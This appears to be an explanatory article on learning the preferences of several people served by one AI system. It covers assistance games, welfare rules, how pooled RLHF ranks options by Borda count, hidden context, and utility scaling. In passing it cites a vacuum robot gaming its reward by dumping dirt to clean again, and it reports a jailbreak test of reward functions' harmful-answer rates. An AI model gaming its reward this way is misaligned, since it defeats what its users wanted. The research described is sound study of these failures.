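# Learning the Preferences of Several People Served by One AI System

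## What changes when an assistant learns from several people instead of one?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a system estimates what a person wants from what that person does, instead of following a goal that a programmer specified in advance. Its main methods were developed for systems that serve a single person, such as a driver or the owner of a household robot. Many systems serve several people, such as a thermostat that heats a whole flat or a hospital robot that delivers to every ward. The people on whose behalf a system should act are its principals, and several principals will usually disagree about something. Much of the single-person theory also applies to groups, but not all of it, and understanding which parts fail requires understanding the single-person case first.

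### Inferring what one person wants

A reward function scores each step of behaviour. Write R(s, a) for the score of taking action a in situation s. A whole course of action is then worth

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later steps count for less. The total stands for the utility of that course of action: how good it is for the person, by the person's own preferences.

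A good reward function R is hard to write by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again repeatedly. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might award +1 for an action that narrows the difference in speed with the nearest car and −1 for one that widens it. This rewards the car for slowing down to match the traffic but ignores how much room it should leave in front of the car behind, so the designer has to keep tuning the reward.

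Inverse reinforcement learning turns the problem round. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In its simplest form the task is to find an R such that

R(demonstration) ≥ R(any other course of action the person could have taken).

A demonstration here is the person's own behaviour, which the system observes as evidence. In the freeway case, the demonstrations are recordings of real drivers on entry ramps, and the learned reward function describes how a typical driver trades speed against safety.

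Many reward functions pass this test. A function that gives zero to everything passes, since it makes every course of action equally good. Multiplying all of a passing function's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, gives another function that passes. This ambiguity hardly matters for copying one person. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering the expert's true reward function. The ambiguity matters more for the goal described in the essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, which is for a system to learn what people care about well enough to do better for them than they could do for themselves. It matters a great deal once a system has to weigh one person's gain against another's, because the outcome then depends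 on the size of the scores.

Real people are also not optimal. The usual repair is the noisy-choice model, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality: a person picks better options more often, but not always. If u(c) is the utility of option c, then

P(person picks c) = exp(β × u(c)) / sum of exp(β × u(c′)) over all the options c′.

The number β measures how consistent the person is. Suppose someone is choosing among three plans for the evening, A, B and C, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to them. At β = 0, they pick each plan with probability one third. At β = 5, they pick A about 71% of the time, B about 26% and C about 4%. At β = 50, they almost always pick A. A system that observes the choices can use the formula with Bayes' rule to infer the person's utilities, raising its credence in those that made the choices likely.

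*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this one formula to interpret many kinds of behaviour as choices. A demonstration is a choice among all the courses of action the person might have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice to stop it rather than leave it alone, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. A row of shoes lined up at the front door is also evidence, since somebody made the effort to line them up. Jeon and colleagues point out that the system has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and may infer the wrong reward if it guesses wrong.

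*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the model as standard, but proposes that β should vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference about people's values needs richer models of how their reasoning falls short. Both points matter for groups, where there is no reason to expect everyone to have the same β.

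When there are only two options the noisy-choice model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. With scores r(x) and r(y) for the options,

P(person prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. The formula has no separate β because the scores are already multiplied by it. For the person above, with β = 5, the scores of A and B differ by 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the chance of preferring A is about 73%.

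Developers of chatbots use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and the system learns a reward function from the comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Training searches for the scores that make thousands of such choices jointly most probable. Because the choices depend only on differences between scores, adding ten points to every answer's score would fit the data equally well. Liu and colleagues also observe that feedback differs between annotators, although the standard formula allows only one reward function, r.

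### Why one person gains by teaching

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the system as a spectator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this is a poor way to get help. Somebody who makes coffee efficiently while a robot looks on teaches it less than somebody who stops to show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when the pot has been left on the hot plate. (Nor, they add, should the robot learn to want coffee. It should learn to get coffee for the person.)

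Their alternative is the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a person and a robot. The reward depends on θ, which describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both players act, see what the other does, and receive the same reward, which is the person's. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to this paper and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues (2014) on "hidden-goal" problems.

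People teach the robot because they share its reward. In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers that the person likes staples in general and makes ninety of them, worth 45.9. A robot that sees one of each makes fifty of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of the person's own items by 0.02 but increases the value of the robot's by 4.1.

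Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) over both rounds, and making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.45. By symmetry, everybody with θ between about 0.45 and 0.55 does best to make one of each, whereas a person who acted as if alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. So a person's best demonstration is not always what that person would do unobserved, even when there is no conflict of interest.

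Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robot watched a demonstration and then had to navigate a grid. Across 500 randomly generated reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach beat demonstrations that simply maximised reward on all three of the paper's measures. The robot also did best when it modelled the demonstrator as moderately consistent. When it modelled the demonstrator as perfect, too many different reward functions predicted the same path, so it could not tell them apart. The demonstrators were simulated, so these results do not show whether people teach this well.

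Later work made the games larger without adding people. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve them with much less computation, and teaching appeared in the solutions to the larger games too. *AssistanceZero* handled an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, while most earlier studies had handled around ten. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for repeated play. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction, even though the two players want the same thing,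 under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

### Several principals, one system

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned in passing that one could extend their game to a group with competing objectives. Two workshop papers with the same main title did so four years later. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, set out the general problem, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, refined it. There are now N people, each with a private reward function R₁, …, R_N, and one system that knows none of them at the start. The system watches everybody's demonstrations and then chooses a single course of action τ to maximise

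W(R₁(τ), R₂(τ), …, R_N(τ)).

In the single-person game, the system and the person had the same objective. With several people, the system maximises a social welfare function W, which combines everyone's utilities into one score for each outcome, while person i still cares only about their own utility, R_i(τ). The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and the argument that people gain by teaching the system well no longer holds as stated.

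Both papers mention two candidates for W. The utilitarian rule adds the utilities, u₁ + … + u_N, and picks the outcome with the largest sum. The maximin rule, which the papers call egalitarian, takes the smallest of the utilities and picks the outcome where that smallest number is highest. A third candidate comes from the theory of bargaining. Nash welfare, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is the product

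(u₁ − d₁) × … × (u_N − d_N),

where dᵢ is a fixed baseline for person i, for instance that person's utility if the system does nothing. The rule applies to outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline, and an outcome that gives somebody no gain at all scores zero however well the others do.

The person with the three evening plans now has a housemate with opposite tastes. They share an assistant, which must pick one plan for both of them. With baselines of zero, the plans compare as follows.

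| Plan | First housemate | Second housemate | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The utilities come from a footnote in the paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues. B wins under all three rules, although it is nobody's favourite. If each housemate shows the assistant their favourite plan, it sees A once and C once but never B. Learning a person's favourite is enough to serve that person well alone, but learning two people's favourites may not be enough to serve them both well, even when both are perfectly consistent and honest.

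The earlier of the two papers applies W to the rewards at each step, and the later one applies it to the totals for a whole course of action. This makes no difference for the utilitarian rule, but it does for maximin. Suppose the assistant takes turns, picking A on Monday and C on Tuesday. Each night at least one housemate gets nothing, so the step-by-step score is 0 + 0 = 0. Over both nights each housemate gets a total of 0.6, so the score on the totals is 0.6. The later definition fits better here because utility means the value of a whole outcome.

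### When personalising is enough

Some systems with several users avoid this problem. If the housemates each listen through their own headphones, the assistant can learn each one's taste separately and play the best music for it. Because each person's utility depends only on their own music, and the assistant can play any combination, this maximises the sum, the minimum and the product of their utilities all at once. Nobody has to compare the housemates' utilities, and neither housemate gains by pretending to have other tastes. The system can therefore use the methods for one person unchanged, running them once for each housemate.

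Both conditions can fail, often without anyone noticing. If the music plays through a kitchen speaker, both people hear it, so the outcome is shared. If they use headphones but the subscription allows only one stream at a time, they can't both listen to what they want at once, so their preferences still compete. And if one of them sings along, the other cares what that person is listening to. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues name recommendation systems, autonomous vehicles and parole algorithms as systems that affect many people at once. Recommendation systems seem suited to personalising, since everyone can get a different feed, but only to the extent that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else. A chatbot can also answer each user differently, but if a developer trains one reward function on everybody's comparisons and uses it for every user, that function is a shared outcome.

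When the outcome is shared, the assistant faces three difficulties that don't arise with a single principal. One is comparing different people's utilities. If we multiply all the first housemate's utilities by three, to 1.8, 1.2 and 0, and divide that housemate's β by three, the noisy-choice formula gives exactly the same probabilities as before, so watching this person choose among the plans could never reveal the change. But the two housemates' utilities now sum to 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 0.6 for C, and the utilitarian assistant switches from B to A. In the part of their paper on repeated choices, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everybody's utilities add up to the same total. This normalisation rescales each person's utilities to a common standard, but we cannot tell from the choices whether it is the right one.

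Another problem is keeping people honest. If the first housemate could convince the assistant that they value A at 1 and the other options at 0, A would have the highest total and that housemate would get 0.6 instead of 0.4.

The last is choosing the rule. The three rules agree about the housemates' evening, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose a fourth plan were worth 0.9 to the first housemate and 0.1 to the second. Its sum would be 1.0, so the utilitarian rule would select it over B, while maximin and Nash welfare would still select B. If the plan were worth 0.2 to the second housemate instead, its product would be 0.18 against 0.16 for B, so Nash welfare would select it too, and only maximin would still select B. Even if neither housemate misrepresented their preferences and the assistant knew both utilities exactly, on a common scale, it could still not know which of these plans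 to pick. Inverse reinforcement learning can at best supply R₁ and R₂, so somebody has to supply W.

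## Can everyone's behaviour be pooled to learn a single reward?

The simplest way to extend preference learning to a group is to put everyone's demonstrations or comparisons into one dataset, without names, and run a single-person method on it. Chatbot developers do roughly this when they train one reward function on many annotators' comparisons. Pooling loses little if people want nearly the same thing, even if their behaviour differs. When they want different things, training still produces a ranking of the options, but the ranking follows a voting rule that the developer may never have meant to adopt.

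### People who nearly agree

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, studied the favourable case. Each action has d features, and person i's reward for it is a weighted sum of them, with weights wᵢ. The assumption is that

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where w* is the same for everybody and ηᵢ is random noise, independent from person to person. Each person behaves optimally by their own weights, and the system sees one stretch of behaviour from each. To defend the assumption for moral questions, the paper borrows an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls: people may share a moral grammar and apply it imperfectly, much as fluent speakers make slips.

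The benchmark is to pick one of the people at random and copy that person throughout. Since reward is a weighted sum of features, two behaviours with the same average features earn the same reward under any weights, including the unknown w*. A system that reproduces the average features of the pooled data therefore does about as well as random copying. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning already does this, so no new algorithm is necessary. The guarantee requires data from many people. With ten features and γ = 0.9, about 266,000 people observed for 44 steps each are enough to come within 1 of the benchmark with 95% confidence, on a scale where the total reward can reach about 32.

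Nothing so far requires the people to be like-minded, but random copying is worth imitating only if they are. Let μ* be the average features of the best behaviour under the shared weights w*, and μᵢ those of person i's behaviour. Judged by w*, person i falls short of the best by w* · (μ* − μᵢ). But person i chose μᵢ because it was best under wᵢ, so wᵢ · (μ* − μᵢ) is at most zero. Since wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, the shortfall is at most −ηᵢ · (μ* − μᵢ), which is small when the noise ηᵢ is small. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each weight, Noothigattu and colleagues show that the average shortfall is at most a constant times dσ. They also give an example where it is that large, so adding more people doesn't make it vanish.

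Estimating the shared weights from people's choices can work better than random copying. Suppose an office assistant orders lunch, and the shared weights count taste and healthiness equally. A balanced meal scores (1, 1) on the two features, a rich one (2, −0.1) and an austere one (−0.1, 2). Under the shared weights, the balanced meal is best, with a total of 2 against 1.9 for each of the others. But a person picks it only if their own two weights are within about 10% of each other. When individual weights are very noisy, few people's are that close, so the most popular meal is not the best one. In simulations of 500 people choosing among options like these, the paper's algorithm searched for the shared weights that would produce the observed split of choices, and could reliably find the best option even when few people chose it. The algorithm assumes Gaussian noise and a single decision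 rather than a sequence.

Sometimes no algorithm can do this. Noothigattu and colleagues added two more features to build a case in which two sets of shared weights have different best options, yet both lead exactly a third of people to choose each of three options. Even with unlimited data, an algorithm could not tell the two sets apart. For any algorithm, there are shared weights under which it does no better than random copying.

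All of this depends on σ being small. For the two housemates with opposite tastes, copying one at random gives each an average utility of 0.3, whereas plan B would give each 0.4.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

With comparisons, it is possible to say exactly what pooling does. Let P(y ≻ z) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z. The Borda rule, named after an eighteenth-century French voting theorist, scores each option by how often it is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative:

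Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ z) over all options z.

(If the draw returns y itself, count it as a tie. This adds the same amount to every option.)

Bradley–Terry learning on the pooled data ranks the options by their Borda scores if the system has unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally likely to come up, and training can give each option any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key identity to a paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave a short proof of the result for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

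Write F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that F(r(y) − r(z)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that someone prefers y to z. Training chooses the scores r that minimise

L(r) = −average over pairs (y, z) of P(y ≻ z) × log F(r(y) − r(z)).

Now move a single score, r(y), up or down. The term for y against z and the term for z against y both change, and since P(z ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ z), the slope of L simplifies to a positive multiple of

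average over z of [F(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the best scores this slope is zero, so

average over z of F(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

In other words, each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Let G(t) be the average of F(t − r(z)) over z. G is the same function for every option, and it increases with t because F is increasing. The last equation then becomes Borda(y) = G(r(y)), so one option has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher learned score.

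The proof assumes that a finite best set of scores exists, which Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee by adding a small penalty on large scores. It does not require anyone's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even if people disagree completely, training will fit the model to their stated preferences, and the resulting scores will rank the options by Borda count.

Here is what that can do. Two answers, y and y′, are on offer, and people always choose the one they value more.

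| | Utility of y | Utility of y′ | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.8 | y |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 | y′ |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.88 | y in 60% of comparisons |

Training gives y the higher score, by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, although y′ is much better on average, assuming the two groups' utilities are on a common scale. A modest lead in score can also make the chatbot give one answer far more often than the other. In the standard method, the trained chatbot gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(k × r), where k sets how hard developers push towards high reward. If the two answers started out equally likely, the chatbot would give y 60% of the time at k = 1 and about 98% of the time at k = 10.

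No other way of processing the same comparisons would reliably fix this. Suppose the majority valued y′ at 0.2 instead of 0.8. They would still choose y, so the data would look the same, but y′ would now average 0.52 and y would be the right choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any algorithm given unlimited anonymous comparisons, there is some population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly.

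It would help here if people made more mistakes. If everybody followed the noisy-choice model with β = 5, the majority would pick y only about 73% of the time, because they care little about the difference, while the minority would almost never pick it. Then y′ would win 56% of comparisons. Once β reaches about 8, the majority answers consistently enough for y to lead again.

The Borda rule is the same as majority rule when there are two options, but with three it can go against both the majority and the average utility. Suppose 60% of people value a film at 1, a concert at 0.1 and a walk at 0, while 40% value the concert at 0.2, the walk at 0.1 and the film at 0. The film beats each alternative with 60% of the vote and has the highest average utility, 0.6 against 0.14 for the concert. But everyone prefers the concert to the walk and 40% prefer it to the film, so its average vote share is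 70%, against 60% for the film, and pooled training ranks the concert first.

The reason is that a Borda score is an average of ranks. It is the share of options each person ranks below the one in question, averaged over people. The film's enthusiasts can only rank it first, however much they love it. Whether that is a fault depends on the case. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours broadly acceptable options over polarising ones, and that its critics find the winners bland. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the alternative, giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous. They also point out that the Borda rule can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

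Ranks depend on which other options are in the data, so near-duplicates can change the result of pooled training. For example, a third answer, z, could be added to the earlier pair. The 60% rank y first, then y′, then z. Another 25% of the population rank y′, y, z, and the remaining 15% rank y′, z, y. Now y wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average and y′ wins 70%. If the dataset also contains a paraphrase of z that people like exactly as much, y wins about 77% and y′ wins 80%, so y′ takes the lead even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues think this matters especially for language models, since they generate many wordings of the same answer. They describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours. When the two versions of z share one weight, y leads again, but someone still has to decide which options count as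 close.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the problem to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the reward function's input. The obvious case is the annotator's identity, but hidden context also includes the day of the week and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. Their example, which has the same structure as the 60/40 example, is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which saves most users a small inconvenience but deprives poorer users of information they may need to afford college.

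Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Suppose the differences between individual utilities and the average utility for each option are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. Then, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. This resembles the like-minded case because disagreement behaves like noise. The college example does not meet this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant than about, say, essay advice.

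Their reply is to learn a distribution of scores for each option instead of one number. In one version, which they call the mean-and-variance model, each option a has a bell curve with mean m(a) and spread s(a), and

P(person prefers a to b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. A wide curve suggests that something outside the data is driving people's answers. Another version, the categorical model, assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. From either, one can calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the options themselves account for. The rest is down to hidden context.

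The first test used made-up data with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was its number. From 0.8 up, it was either twice the number or 0, depending on a hidden coin flip. Average utility therefore rises steadily all the way to 1, but the Borda score drops sharply at 0.8, so the option at 1, which has the highest average utility, ranks below the one at 0.5. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda scores closely, and the new method correctly showed wide distributions above 0.8.

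The larger test used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 when the halves were combined without labels. So the method detected that the combined data mixed two standards. The researchers then tried jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer) and counted how often each reward function scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

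| Reward function | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, combined data, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, combined data, cautious use | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious use means judging an answer by the bottom 1% point of its distribution, so that it scores badly if it is bad by either standard. The improvement comes entirely from this caution, since the new method did worse than the ordinary one without it. The disagreement in this test was also between two sets of instructions, and most developers would want a chatbot to refuse when those conflict. When two groups of people disagree, it is less clear that the more negative view should win. In the college example, caution might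 well count against the grant information, since most users dislike it. A developer can use a wide distribution as a reason to find out who disagrees and why, as Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest.

### Overruling a preference that everybody shares

The Borda rule at least respects unanimity. If everybody prefers y to y′, then anyone who prefers y′ to some third option also prefers y to it, so y must have the higher Borda score. But the theorem assumes that training can set each option's score independently. A real reward function has to score answers that were not in its training data, so it computes scores from features of the answers, and changing how it scores one answer changes the scores of others.

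Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can break unanimity. For linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, they constructed a case with six options, made up of three main ones and a near-copy of each. As a numerical example, suppose two thirds of people value an option with features (x₁, x₂) at x₁ + x₂, and the remaining third value it at −x₁. The near-copies of main options a and b score 0.01 lower than the originals on the first feature. The other four options are:

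| Option | Features | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Learned score (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.9 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everybody prefers c′ to c, but the learned reward ranks c′ below c. Almost all of the training loss comes from the disputed comparisons among a, b and c. The reward that best fits those comparisons overall puts nearly all its weight on x₁, which makes c′ score slightly lower than c. Ranking this pair wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, because the two options have almost the same features. Ge and colleagues show that the same failure can occur with any loss function in a broad family that includes Bradley–Terry, even when everybody's complete ranking is available.

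Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give a simpler example of what goes wrong, with just one person, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Suppose the person values options at 0.5x₁ + x₂, and the options are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). Their values are 0.5, 0 and 0.005. If training must keep the length of the weight vector at 1, it puts nearly all the weight on x₁, where the options differ most, and wrongly ranks (0, 0) above (−0.01, 0.01). With several people, the weights stay small even without an imposed limit, because a disputed pair appears in the data in both directions, so any large gap between the two scores incurs a large penalty.

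Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with two more flexible kinds of reward function: polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given suitable bounds on their parameters. Their polynomial example needs d(d + 1) + 2 options for degree d, which is 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree ten. They also showed that, for linear rewards and under further assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons point equally in all directions in feature space and all have the same length. Comparisons in real datasets don't have these properties, but developers have some control over which comparisons they collect.

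Developers can also change the rule, often by replacing a split vote on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues connect this practice to another voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues proved that every rule relying only on majority verdicts violates unanimity in some case. Such a rule treats a preference held by 51% of people the same as one held by everyone. Their own rule therefore adds the unanimous preferences as constraints. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violated unanimity and majority preferences less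 often than linear Bradley–Terry learning on both synthetic and real data, though making it efficient for large numbers of options is an open problem.

These theorems show that the failure is possible but give little indication of how often it happens. The linear analysis doesn't cover the common practice of training the features along with the weights, and thousands of annotators will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a developer trains a chatbot on a short list of written principles, with each principle treated as a voter. An answer could then receive a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

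### Majorities that go in circles

Sometimes there is no sensible ranking for a reward function to represent. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Pooled Bradley–Terry learning ranks B first because it wins 55% of its comparisons on average, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. The 65% who prefer A to B might reasonably object, but whichever answer came first, a majority would prefer another.

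One reply is to choose a lottery over the answers instead of a single answer. Define the margin of y over z as

M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y).

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that its expected margin against any other lottery is at least zero, meaning that people do not on average prefer what the other lottery produces. Such a lottery always exists. In the example, the margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A, and the maximal lottery gives A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Its expected margin against always giving A is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0, and its margins against always giving B and always giving C are also zero. The lottery gives B least often, although the Borda rule ranks B first. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks that option.

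Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training a chatbot. Developers still fit a model to people's comparisons, but it predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, without giving either a score of its own. They then look for a policy π, a rule for choosing answers, that solves

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers π's answer to π′'s. In practice the chatbot trains against versions of itself, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. As Halpern and colleagues explain, exact copies of an answer do not disturb this lottery but near-copies can, even when they are almost identical.

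Under Bradley–Terry noise, the method also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on total utility of any method that uses only anonymous comparisons, but it cannot recover information missing from those comparisons. In the 60/40 example, a majority prefers y to y′ and there is no cycle, so Nash learning would always choose y, just as it would if the 40% barely cared.

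## Can preferences learned from each person separately be added together?

The other way to extend preference learning to a group is to infer a separate reward function for each person and then combine them with a social welfare function. Fickinger and colleagues give this as their first example of how to learn from several people's demonstrations. It keeps information that pooling discards, and it lets the designer choose the rule for combining preferences instead of getting the Borda rule by accident. But most rules need one person's reward values to be comparable with another's, and methods designed for a single person had no need to make them comparable.

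### What one person's choices reveal

In the classical theory of utility, the most informative choices are those between gambles. Suppose the assistant offers the first housemate either plan B for certain, or a gamble that gives plan A with probability p and plan C otherwise. The housemate is indifferent when

u(B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C).

With the utilities from before (0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C), this happens at p = 2/3, so B is two thirds of the way up from C to A. Multiplying all three utilities by three, or adding ten to each, leaves p at 2/3. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that, in general, consistent choices between gambles determine a person's utilities except for the unit and the zero point.

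Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this to behaviour that unfolds over time. For each kind of evidence, they asked which changes to a reward function would leave the evidence exactly the same, even with unlimited data. Choices between gambles over whole courses of action still leave the unit open. They also leave the zero point open, in a more complicated way known as potential shaping. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), and add

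γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole course of action these additions cancel, except for −Φ(s₀) from the starting situation. If every possible start has the same Φ, every total shifts by the same amount and no choice changes. Ignoring discounting, someone who walks to the shop and buys bread may value the walk at 0 and the bread at 10, or the walk at 4 and the bread at 6. This is another reason to apply maximin to totals and not step by step, since the lowest reward at each step would depend on how the system happened to split the total.

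A person's mistakes can be more informative than perfect choices, because under the noisy-choice model people make more mistakes when the options are close in utility. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a decision problem in which a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward, while a noisy person's behaviour reveals it completely. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour, including an empty one in which nothing happens, would determine the reward for every possible step, including its unit and zero point. They warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also assumes that β is known, because choices alone determine only the product of β and utility, as with the first housemate's tripled utilities.

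More varied evidence doesn't separate the two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered a person who takes action a in situation s with probability π(a|s), and found all the reward functions that would lead a noisy chooser to behave this way:

R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next situation).

Here v can be any function, so it adds one free number for each situation. Watching the same person in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor γ, leaves only a constant unknown. But Cao and colleagues assume that the system knows β. If it doesn't, further watching can't reveal the unit of the person's rewards, because someone with twice the rewards and half the β would behave identically in every environment.

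### Mistaking consistency for intensity

Two colleagues share an office, and a system sets the temperature. One would gain 1 from a warm office but chooses carelessly, with β = 1. The other would gain 0.5 from a cool office and chooses carefully, with β = 4. When offered the choice, the first picks warm about 73% of the time and the second picks cool about 88% of the time. If the system assumes β = 1 for both, it infers that the first would gain 1 from warmth and the second would gain 2 from coolness. It therefore cools the office, although warming it would produce the larger total gain.

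The noisy-choice model that Fickinger and colleagues use for repeated choices gives everybody the same β, so using it would lead to this mistake. There is little warning of this in the literature on learning one person's preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that a wrong β is the only error in the noisy-choice model that leaves the inferred ordering of one person's possible policies unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the freedom to rescale rewards "unproblematic" because rescaling does not change the person's preference ordering. That is correct for one person, but when two people's preferences are added together, the ratio between their scales can decide the outcome.

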